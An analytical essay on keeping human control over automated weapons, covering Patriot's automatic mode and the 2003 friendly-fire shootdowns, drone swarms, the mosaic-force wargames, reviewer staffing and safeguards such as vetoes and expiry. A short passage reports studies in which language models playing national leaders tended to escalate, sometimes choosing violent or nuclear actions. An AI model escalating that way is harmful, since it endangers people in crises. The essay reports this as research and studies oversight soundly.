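The best-documented example is Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic mode therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop.

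An engagement goes roughly like this:

1. Before any attack, the crew selects the mode, loads the codes that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, and sets the launchers to ready or standby. Engineers have already written the criteria for telling one kind of object from another.
2. The radar detects an object, and software starts a "track", which is a running record of its position and movement.
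3. Software compares the track with the criteria and labels it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars).
4. The system sends out a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. This is called "identification friend or foe", or IFF.
5. An icon on the screen shows the operator the result. The operator can add what the radar can't measure, such as which aircraft are due back.
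6. The operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode lets it happen.
7. The interceptor steers itself to the target, and the operator can still abort it in flight.

Most of the selection happens at step 3. By step 6, the operator is looking at an icon and has little to judge except whether its label is right.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where almost anything arriving during a nuclear war would have been a warhead. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are easier to make, so crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode when the Army fielded the system in 1984. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.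 He also criticises the mode for being almost all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where a crew could influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

### Swarms and networks that pass targets along

In a network, one machine can find a target and another can attack it. In Galdorisi's version of the missile salvo that Work described, the high-flying missile also directs the others to their targets, using the ships' electronic emissions. Galdorisi also mentions a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that people can retarget in flight, so a networked weapon doesn't have to exclude people.

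In a hypothetical search for rocket launchers, a scout drone finds one and sends its position, the time and a confidence score to five armed drones. Each armed drone calculates how soon it could reach the launcher and broadcasts the result. The drone that can arrive first takes the target, and the others remove it from their target lists. After the strike, the scout checks the launcher and puts it back on the list if it survived. People have set the target type, the area, the time limit and perhaps the number of attacks, but no person has chosen this particular launcher as a target.

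Limits that work for a single weapon can fail in a network. For example, a commander might allow a group of drones three attacks in total, which the drones track with a shared count. If jamming splits them into two groups before the first attack, each group will still have three attacks left on its count, so together they may make six. Engineers can prevent this by assigning one attack each to three of the drones before launch. The total then holds even if the links fail, but an unused attack may be stuck on a drone far from any target.

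Reports can also go out of date. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres in 30 seconds, so a drone acting on a report that old may find a different vehicle at the reported position. The commander can set a maximum age for reports, but the limit works only if each report carries the time of the original observation. If each drone instead records when it relayed the report, an old sighting will look recent.

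Errors can spread in the same way. A radar crew that has already seen another crew's label is a poor check on it, like a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a target. The commander can't tell from two matching reports whether the crews judged independently.

### How much time a person has

A missile skimming the waves may stay below a ship's horizon until it is roughly 20 km away. If the ship detects it at that distance, the missile will arrive in about 65 seconds at Mach 0.9 and about 20 seconds at Mach 3, taking the speed of sound near sea level as about 340 metres per second.

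The crew can't use all of this time. The calculation below uses invented assumptions. The ship must hit the missile at least 2 km away, its interceptor averages 600 metres per second, and tracking takes five seconds and launching two. A person needs three seconds to take in the picture and ten to judge it, as in Trabucco's drone case.

| | Mach 0.9 | Mach 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the missile hits the ship | 65 seconds | 20 seconds |
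| Time until it is 2 km away | 59 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time left for a decision, after tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight | 48 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time a person needs | 13 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Result | 35 seconds to spare | 6 seconds short |

A person can decide on up to three slow missiles in a row, but deciding on four would take 52 seconds, which is longer than the crew has.

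Networking can also give the crew more time. If an aircraft overhead detects the Mach 3 missile at 26 km and passes the track to the ship, the crew gets just over 13 seconds, which is barely enough. A navy could use the same data link to keep a person in the decision or to fire sooner without one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's findings.

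The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. Its criteria were so broad that a jet descending to land met them, because engineers had based them on the many such missiles in the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer the IFF query, probably because its power supply had failed without warning the aircrew. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

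The crew had about a minute to decide, which was enough time by the arithmetic above. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they thought a missile was about to hit them, and nothing on the screen gave them a reason to wait. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

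Commanders then looked for a way to check targets again before firing. Hawley says that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

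US Central Command's public summary differs from Hawley's account on whether anyone meant to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their reports made all of them more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account is probably the better guide to the technical failure, because he led the Army laboratory's work on the shootdowns and gives a mechanism, while the summary doesn't explain why a jet looked like a missile. If he is right, an order that was supposed to preserve a human decision set off the shot. If Central Command is right, people did decide to fire, but their apparently separate confirmations may have come from the same error.

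Two of the eleven engagements Patriot units made in that war (18 percent) destroyed friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be about friendly aircraft. As with the few launchers among many trucks, even an accurate classifier can be unsafe to leave in automatic mode when real targets are so heavily outnumbered.

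The board judged the missile defence itself a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage. But it found that the system's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match.

Other official findings put much of the blame on training and trust:

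- The British inquiry found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, not the specific Iraqi ones or how to spot false alarms.
- Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let the officers' skill in following all the other air traffic atrophy.
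- The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard, as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, recounts.

Hawley adds that tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks. Engineers hadn't fully fixed the problem, and the warnings hadn't reached the people who wrote the training courses. After 1991, the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. The operators who trusted the system were following their training.

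After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

The Army later added more oversight of each engagement and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened when tests departed from the script.

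Having a person decide whether to fire does not by itself prevent mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew had mistaken a jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, after months of Houthi missile attacks on the Navy. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Much like the Patriot crews, the captain was dealing with an aircraft mislabeled as a missile and had strong reason to expect missiles.

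### Safeguards and what they assume

Engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways to keep people involved after activation, or to make the earlier decisions count for more.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | A person can stop a shot or the whole system | The person is alert, sees the error and has time to act |
| Automatic expiry | The authority to fire lapses unless someone renews it | Renewal remains a real decision, and a lapse won't leave people undefended |
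| Re-entry points | The system hands certain decisions back to a person | Someone can define in advance which cases need a person |
| Preferences in the software | Engineers build the commander's priorities into every automated choice | The commander can state them in advance, in terms that software can measure |

When all goes well, a veto lets the machine act without waiting for a person. But it relies on people staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, which they do badly. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American air defences had long operated under a rule requiring "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience officials treated a "warm body" at the console as enough. He thinks a poorly trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice, whatever the mode.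 The Army board held that the officer in the F/A-18 case had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

Automatic expiry would guard against people forgetting what they have switched on. For example, automatic mode could revert to semi-automatic after ten minutes unless an officer renewed it. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, the officer either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. If that mode had expired, his order would only have made the launchers ready. But renewing every ten minutes means 144 renewals a day, and an officer would soon stop thinking about them. Automatic mode could also expire during an attack. Engineers could delay expiry while the system is tracking a missile, but a false track would then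 delay it too.

Re-entry points come closest to the decision leverage points that Hawley found missing. Software might pause for a person's decision when the IFF reply and the flight path disagree, or after a set number of shots. But the software has to detect that a case is unusual. The Tornado met every criterion for a missile, so a rule to pause when the classification was uncertain wouldn't have saved it. A fixed rule requiring a person's approval for any target on the published route back to the airfield would have made the system pause, and might have saved the aircraft, if someone had told the battery where the route was. The British inquiry found that whoever wrote the return procedures hadn't taken the batteries' positions into account.

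Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, want governments to build command pathways through which people can take back control. They assume that the weapon already complies with the law and that people will rarely need to override it. Their example is the Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of an American nuclear strike, although his computers rated it as highly reliable. He could stop the warning because it had to go through him. If the computers had sent it directly to the next level of command, he would have had to notice the error and intervene, which is much harder.

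Jensen and Sharp recognise that people hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, and they want commanders to encourage overrides when circumstances call for them. But they would punish people whose override was unjustified and made things worse, though not anyone who had good reasons, whatever the result. Even so, an officer with seven seconds to decide may conclude that doing nothing is safer for his career. A military that wants people to use the override would have to examine failures to intervene as closely as it examines overrides.

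### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, argue that human approval of a strike comes too late. By then, algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person can choose only from the options that remain. Stopping for approval at each earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intent into the software, so that it shapes every step.

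They describe a machine's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, much as a sound is a mixture of low and high notes. The slow components are things that rarely change, such as the mission's aim, policy and rules. The fast ones are reactions to what is happening nearby. A(f) stands for how much of each component the machine's behaviour contains, and W(f) for the weight that its commanders and engineers give to each. Applying one to the other gives the behaviour that results:

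S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The weights work like the sliders on a stereo's equaliser. For a drone hunting rocket launchers, the instruction "attack only launchers, and nothing near the clinic" would be slow and keep its full weight. Changing course to avoid jamming would be fast, and the commander could turn such reactions up or down as conditions change. Annett and Giordano also want to use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between yes and no, so that control can shift gradually between people and machines.

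The article's criticism of last-minute approval is right, and it applies to any system in which software has narrowed the options. Its remedy is much less developed. Speed of change is a poor guide to which behaviour a commander should restrain. Breaking off an attack because a bus has appeared and switching to a new target without asking are both fast reactions to local conditions, so turning down all the fast components would suppress both. The weights can treat them differently only if someone has anticipated the bus and the software can recognise it. The article also uses S(f) inconsistently, for the resulting behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in the caption to its diagram.

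The proposal also assumes that a commander can turn intent into numerical weights and predict how changing them will affect the machine's behavior. Annett and Giordano report no trial in which officers did either. A useful first test would have officers set the weights for a simulated mission and predict how the machine will behave, then introduce an unexpected event.

### When machines face each other

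So far only one side has had an automated system. If both sides have one, each system may react to the other's reactions. Researchers who worry about this use the term "flash wars", according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

In a hypothetical exchange between two autonomous systems, one fires a single shot by mistake. Each system answers every incoming shot with two of its own, and each answer takes five seconds. After one minute, the twelfth answer contains 4,096 shots, if the ammunition lasts. If each system instead fires one shot for each it receives, the twelfth answer is still a single shot. A supervisor who needs a minute to work out what is happening would be too late to prevent the escalation, so the outcome depends on the rules people chose beforehand.

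People could also cap each side at ten shots until someone renews the authority to fire. The exchange in the model then ends after 20 seconds and 20 shots. But if only one side has a cap, the exchange ends with the other side firing 16 shots at it without return fire. Each side therefore has a reason to want a cap on the other but not on itself.

The evidence that real systems would behave like this is thin. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. This is worrying because a government that hands control to its machines as a threat gives up the means to back down when it most needs to. RAND's researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at reading an opponent's signals, especially signals that it wants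 to de-escalate. But they called their study exploratory, and it drew on a game with imagined forces, which can show how things could go wrong but not how likely that is.

Experiments with language models are further removed from weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of twelve newer models had similar results. These models were writing policy in a game, not controlling interceptors, and the researchers gave them no military training. The results are a reason to keep such models away from decisions about going to war, but they are little evidence of how two missile defences would interact.

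There is also reason to expect restraint. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If both countries are sure to keep that ability, neither gains much by striking first, even if a skirmish between their machines goes badly. That argument concerns nuclear war, and the skirmish itself could still sink ships.

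The 2003 shootdowns may be better evidence than any game because they were real events. Both aircraft belonged to the battery's own side, so the shootdowns led to grief and an inquiry. If the same mistakes had brought down an opposing country's aircraft during a crisis, they could have started an exchange like the one in the model.

### A decision about a target or about a category

Supporters argue that people can exercise real control by setting limits beforehand, and missile defence is their strongest example. A crew that switches on automatic mode during a mass attack knows what the system will shoot at and why, and has decided that it should. Asking the crew to approve each shot, they say, would only add delay. Hawley, though critical, accepts this for attacks by many ballistic missiles at once. He warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also do harm, by interfering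 when it needs to act quickly.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that if a reviewer can't check what the software proposes in the time available, the review slows the system down without making it safer. The article says a military should then either slow or narrow the operation until review is possible, or admit that the attack is autonomous and design its controls accordingly. On this view, responsibility shifts towards the developers, the testers and the commanders who set the limits, because they made the decision that counted. This would be fairer than blaming the operator, as long as someone records who set which limit.

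The objection is that the people who set the limits decide on a category of target rather than on each individual target. Nobody on the ground in 2003 decided to shoot down a Tornado. Engineers had decided long before that an object with a certain flight path and no IFF reply was an anti-radiation missile, and the crew had learned to accept that label. Campaigners who want a human judgment on each attack would say that this attack happened without one.

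How much this matters depends on how much judgment is still needed once a target has been correctly classified. A missile flying at a ship is a lawful target wherever it came from, and at sea there is rarely anyone near enough to be harmed by the interception. Almost nothing is left to judge, so deciding to attack the category is nearly the same as deciding to attack the target. With a rocket launcher on a road, someone still has to consider who is nearby, and no person does this if a network of drones finds and destroys launchers without human approval.

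Even in missile defence, people keep control only if they revise the category of targets when circumstances change. During the 2003 war, commanders could see that there were many coalition aircraft in the air and that Iraqi missiles were rare. After the Tornado was shot down, they also knew that the criteria could misclassify a friendly jet as a missile. In the ten days before a battery shot down the F/A-18, they changed the launchers' standby setting but left the batteries in automatic mode.

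## Agility in force structure: organising units so that people can keep deciding

The Patriot batteries would have needed trained people with the time and authority to reconsider and change the settings during those ten days in 2003. Human control of a weapon therefore depends partly on how a force organises its people and equipment. An agile force can regroup its crewed and uncrewed units, move operators to wherever there is a backlog of decisions, and keep fighting after an enemy's first strike, so in principle it has less need to hand decisions to machines.

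The ability to survive a first strike matters because people fire early when they fear being hit, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado. If their radar and launchers had been uncrewed, and the Army had placed many more nearby, an officer elsewhere could have waited and risked only equipment. But this works only if nobody else is relying on the battery for protection.

### The mosaic force

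*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) sets out the fullest plan for such a force. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, produced the study for DARPA. American forces rely on a fairly small number of expensive ships, aircraft and ground formations, each with its own sensors, weapons and commanders. The study proposes replacing some of these with many smaller units that each do only one or two jobs. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed boats could replace three destroyers.

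People would command this force, and software would assemble the units for each task:

1. The commander decides on an overall approach and enters the tasks, with their location, timing, priority and acceptable risk.
2. The software works out which units are within reach of the commander's communications, and the commander chooses which of them to make available.
3. The units "bid" for each task, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers to passengers. A bid depends on things like distance, equipment and condition.
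4. The software groups the best bidders and proposes one or more plans.
5. The commander picks a plan, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.
6. The units carry out the plan and report back when they finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about.

Command would depend on which radio links are available. If jamming cut a headquarters off from half its units, the software would put those units under a commander who could still reach them. This is useful because someone nearby could take over a weapon that would otherwise have to return to base or continue on its own.

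This approach preserves less human control over individual attacks than it might seem to. Under what the study calls "human command and machine control", the commander approves a plan that may contain many attacks, and the uncrewed units then act autonomously. None of the six steps requires a person to look at a particular rocket launcher and check who is beside it. A force could add that step, but it would need more people or more time.

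Clark and colleagues also expect the software to let "very junior leaders" command their part of the force with hardly any staff. Such a leader may know the area better than a distant general, but has fewer colleagues who might notice that a target is wrong. Clark and colleagues also suggest that traditional crewed units may be better for counter-insurgency, which requires predictable behaviour and frequent use of human operators. Those campaigns usually take place among civilians, where judging each attack matters most.

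### What the wargames showed

The think tank tested the idea in three wargames set around 2035. The first involved an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo, the second a regional power attacking American allies, and the third an enemy network of missiles and sensors in Tanzania and Kenya. In each game, one team commanded a traditional force and another a mosaic force of roughly equal capability. To create the mosaic force, the designers moved about a tenth of projected procurement spending into smaller units, which gave it more than $100 billion worth of them. The mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells, which used a simple version of the software.

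The mosaic teams did better on most measures, but the set-up favoured them in several ways.

| Result | What limits it |
| --- | --- |
| Mosaic teams planned faster, and their planning times varied less | Software built their plans, while the traditional team worked by hand |
| They carried out more actions at once | They had more people in total |
| In the third game they reached their objectives after two phases, and the traditional team was still trying in the third | The enemy followed a script, which the organisers could adjust |
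| They lost more units in the third game, but these cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's losses | The designers assumed that small units were expendable once deployed |

The designers also assumed that engineers had solved the main problems with supplies, communications, planning software and autonomous vehicles. The games can therefore suggest how people might use such a force, but not whether anyone can build it.

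The most important finding for human control is that the players readily trusted the software. Clark and colleagues report that the players accepted most of its plans and tended to do so "without significant question or analysis". Teams focused on a single score that the software gave each plan. The researchers wanted to know whether commanders could come to trust such a system, so they count this acceptance as partly good news. However, automation bias would produce the same behaviour. They attribute the players' acceptance partly to the simplified software, which gave players little to examine and couldn't explain its plans in detail. The study did not include a deliberately bad plan to test whether the players would catch it.

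Players who disliked all the plans couldn't write their own. They had to change their orders and ask the software for new plans, partly to stop them from falling back on habit. A real commander under this rule could refuse any plan but would depend on the software for an alternative.

The third game also produced some evidence that a force can gain some speed by letting more people decide, without giving the decisions to software. Members of the traditional team who had played before now assumed that the crews under them would make more decisions for themselves. The team spent less time planning tactics, and the gap in the number of actions narrowed. The gain didn't last, because the team went back to detailed planning as its losses grew, and its fifth turn took so long that there was no time for a sixth.

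### Why uncrewed aircraft can need more people

American experience suggests that a force of many uncrewed vehicles would still need many people. Galdorisi cites Air Force estimates, now more than a decade old, of about 168 people for a Predator drone, 180 for a Reaper and 300 for a Global Hawk. General Philip Breedlove, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said staffing unmanned aircraft was the service's number one manning problem.

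These people are shared among several aircraft. In 2011 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported similar figures, with up to 180 people running a patrol of four drones that watched an area day and night. They included mechanics and intelligence analysts as well as pilots. Round-the-clock work also requires more staff, because keeping one seat occupied takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, before anyone takes leave. A pilot's seat and a sensor operator's seat together need nine people.

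Estimates of how many people a Global Hawk patrol needs depend heavily on who is counted. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* put the number at about 260, including some 160 who analysed images, while an officer quoted in Dawn put it at 400 or more. The spokesman warned against comparing the Global Hawk directly with the smaller drones, because it collects information on a much larger scale. In Dawn's report, an Air Force official said that drones had more people "in the loop" than crewed aircraft, but he meant everyone involved, most of whom had no part in approving an attack.

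The Air Force has also struggled to fill the jobs that matter most for control. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that it had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets. The Air Force wanted enough of them by 2024 to give crews regular breaks from combat, but GAO found that it wasn't tracking its progress. An earlier GAO report, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the Air Force had set staffing levels without counting all the tasks that drone units perform, and recommended a minimum crew ratio.

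There seems to be no newer public count of people per patrol, and the recent figures are for aircraft. The Air Force had 182 Reapers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that combat losses have since cut the fleet to about 135. An official said the fleet had still met every combat requirement. The crews of the lost aircraft were on the ground elsewhere and could fly others, so the losses did not necessarily reduce the number of people who can make decisions.

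The replacement could reverse that. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force wants a drone that is easy to mass-produce and cheap enough to lose. If it buys many more drones without adding crews, each crew will have to supervise more of them, subject to the limits that the operator-to-vehicle formula implies.

### How many reviewers a day of targets needs

In an invented example, a force proposes 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number the United States and Israel struck on the first day of the campaign against Iran. Two people review each target independently, and each spends ten minutes on it.

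1,000 targets × 2 reviewers × 10 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours

The review work fills 42 eight-hour shifts a day. If each person works five shifts a week, the force needs 59 reviewers. Few people can judge targets for eight hours without a break. If each person can review for only six hours a shift, the force needs 56 shifts a day and 79 reviewers.

Even 79 people is less than half the number the Air Force counted for one Reaper patrol, so a rich military that says it lacks the people for careful review has probably chosen to assign its people to other work. It would still have to train the reviewers and give them sources independent of the software's.

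Uneven demand is harder to deal with. If the 1,000 targets arrive steadily, 14 reviewers on duty at a time can keep up, because they can handle 42 an hour. If the force splits the 14 equally between two brigades, each group of seven can handle 21 an hour. Suppose that in one hour the northern brigade gets 35 targets and the southern brigade gets five. The northern reviewers fall behind by 14 targets while the southern reviewers have little to do. If all 14 reviewers share the work, they can finish all 40 targets within the hour.

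This is the best case for agility, since the force gains time for human decisions without hiring anyone. But the southern reviewers don't know the northern area, and may not realise that Tuesday is market day or that a former barracks now houses refugees. If they need 15 minutes for each review instead of ten, they can complete only 21 of the 28 extra reviews within the hour, and the other seven will have to wait. A force could reduce both problems by rotating reviewers through each other's areas in quiet periods. Reviewers who work remotely also need a link that jamming can't easily break.

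### The pressure from Ukraine

When an army can't replace its drone operators fast enough, those who remain have more work to do. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit that hunts for Ukrainian forces well behind the front line. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. After a 70 percent loss, each remaining operator would have to do the work of more than three people to keep the same number of drones flying.

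The brigade can fly fewer drones, borrow operators or let software do more. Borrowing is hard because other units are short of people too. According to the article, frontline units have 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some only 30 percent. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were avoiding mobilisation.

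Fedorov wanted to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them control their drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. Remote control protects operators and, unlike full autonomy, leaves the decisions with people, but it depends on a reliable link. Ukraine has already tried it with armed ground robots, which officials say held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025, with soldiers reloading them every 48 hours. Remote control does less to relieve the shortage of people, because someone still has to operate each robot, so that shortage is a stronger argument for autonomy than the operators' safety.

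The shortage of people is a much smaller problem for reviewing targets than for flying, which requires thousands of pilots to work within reach of Russian drones. According to the article, Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy "assets" a week, and people still validate targets. If each asset needed two reviewers for ten minutes each, checking all of them would take 4,000 hours a week, or 100 full-time people. Many of the assets will never become targets, and even a depleted army can probably find 100 people for work they can do far from the front.

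### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them across the armed forces (Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). The other eleven each cover a region or a particular task.

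The command doesn't exist yet, but should be established about a year after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Project Agincourt is preparing for it, led by Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, as his deputy. In mid-October, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services will also set up its own component command. By early December there were doubts about whether the annual defence act would support the plan. U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up a separate body with almost the same name in April.

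The plan grew quickly after April, when Hegseth told Congress to expect only a "sub-unified" command, under an existing one. At about the same time, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

Hegseth wants agility mainly in buying and improving equipment. He said that Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Project Agincourt is meant to bring operators together with entrepreneurs and to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, but those decisions seem to be about what to buy and build. The stated aims don't cover how many people should supervise the new weapons or review their targets. A command with the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth promised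 might be well placed to set those numbers, since it could plan the crews along with the drones.

### Adapting between engagements

An Australian proposal shows how quick adaptation could help people keep control but could also undermine them. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues call for a specialist element in the Australian Army that modifies robots and their software between engagements, ideally within 24 to 48 hours of noticing a problem. They consider adaptation during a fight unrealistic with current technology. They distinguish adaptability from flexibility, which means choosing among existing options, and from resilience, which may only restore a unit to the state in which it failed.

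In one example, Russian troops adopted new camouflage in 2022 that made the recognition software on Ukrainian drones less effective. Soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained the software with new images and restored its performance within days. The same kind of team could correct a dangerous error. If the Army had had such a team in 2003, with the authority to act, the team might have narrowed the criteria that caused a Tornado to be mistaken for a missile.

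West and colleagues see a risk in leaving this work to improvisation. Units that change their own software may skip quality checks, and drones of the same type may behave differently. Each change also makes an operator's past experience a less reliable guide to how the weapon will behave. The American directive requires a new senior review for substantial changes. Such reviews can't happen every night, so an army that updates its weapons nightly will be tempted to call every change minor. A safer rule would let field teams immediately narrow what a weapon may attack, but make them wait for approval before widening it.

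### Whether the saved time goes to people

The case for agility assumes that a force will use some of the time it saves to make better decisions. It might simply attack more often. In an invented example, a planning cell takes an hour to prepare a strike plan and spends 50 minutes building it and ten checking the targets. New software cuts the building time to ten minutes. The cell can now use each hour in several ways:

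| Plans per hour | Time to check each plan |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 10 minutes |

All three choices keep a person in the loop, but the time to check each plan differs. At one plan an hour, people have five times as long as before to check each plan. At three plans an hour, they have no more time than before, and wrongful attacks triple if each plan contains as many mistakes as it used to.

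The advocates of agile forces mostly have the last row in mind. Clark and colleagues propose to judge their approach by how many dilemmas a force creates for the enemy and how quickly. They acknowledge as a disadvantage that a commander who keeps sending plans back for revision could lose some of the advantage in tempo. Mitchell Institute's *Restoring America’s Military Competitiveness* likewise presents the mosaic design as a way to act faster. CNAS (2020) anticipated networks of people and machines fighting at a much higher tempo than was previously possible. The wargames measured planning time and the number of actions, but not whether the players judged targets any better.

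Commanders have a serious reason to choose speed. If a rocket launcher fires every twenty minutes, an extra forty minutes of checking may lead to more deaths on their own side. This reason is weaker for a fixed target such as a bridge, so an agile force could work quickly on the launchers and slowly on everything else.

Agility could also give people more time by slowing the enemy down. The mosaic force is supposed to confuse enemy commanders with many possible attacks, and if they hesitate, its own commanders have more time to think. According to a later account from NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the advantage lies in having more possible courses of action than the opponent. One of these could be to wait for better information. But the wargames had no live enemy to confuse, so this part of the theory remains untested.

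The evidence so far suggests that a force will use its agility to operate faster unless something stops it. One safeguard would be a minimum number of reviewers for every hundred proposed targets, like the minimum crew ratio that GAO wanted for drone units. A commander who ran short would have to borrow reviewers or slow down. Commanders would ask for exceptions during heavy fighting, when there are the most targets and reviewers are most tired, so the rule would need to specify who may grant an exception and for how long.

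## Testing whether human control is real

Human reviewers may approve whatever the software proposes, even when there are enough of them and they have good displays. An hour-long visit won't reveal this, because they will be reading screens and pressing buttons either way. To test whether they control the weapon, an evaluator has to change something, such as adding a wrong target or cutting the radio link, and see whether a person's response changes the outcome.

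### Nominal control and the person who takes the blame

Diplomats at the Geneva talks use the term "nominal human control" for a human role that is mostly a formality. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence research laboratory apply it to people whom a force includes mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, and who have little or no power over what the system does.

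In a hypothetical case, an operator has 20 seconds to assess each target, sees only a cropped picture and needs a colonel's permission to refuse a strike. She approves one that kills a family, and the log correctly records that she pressed the button. If investigators look no further than the log, she becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a result that depended mostly on whoever set the time limit, chose what she could see and required the colonel's permission.

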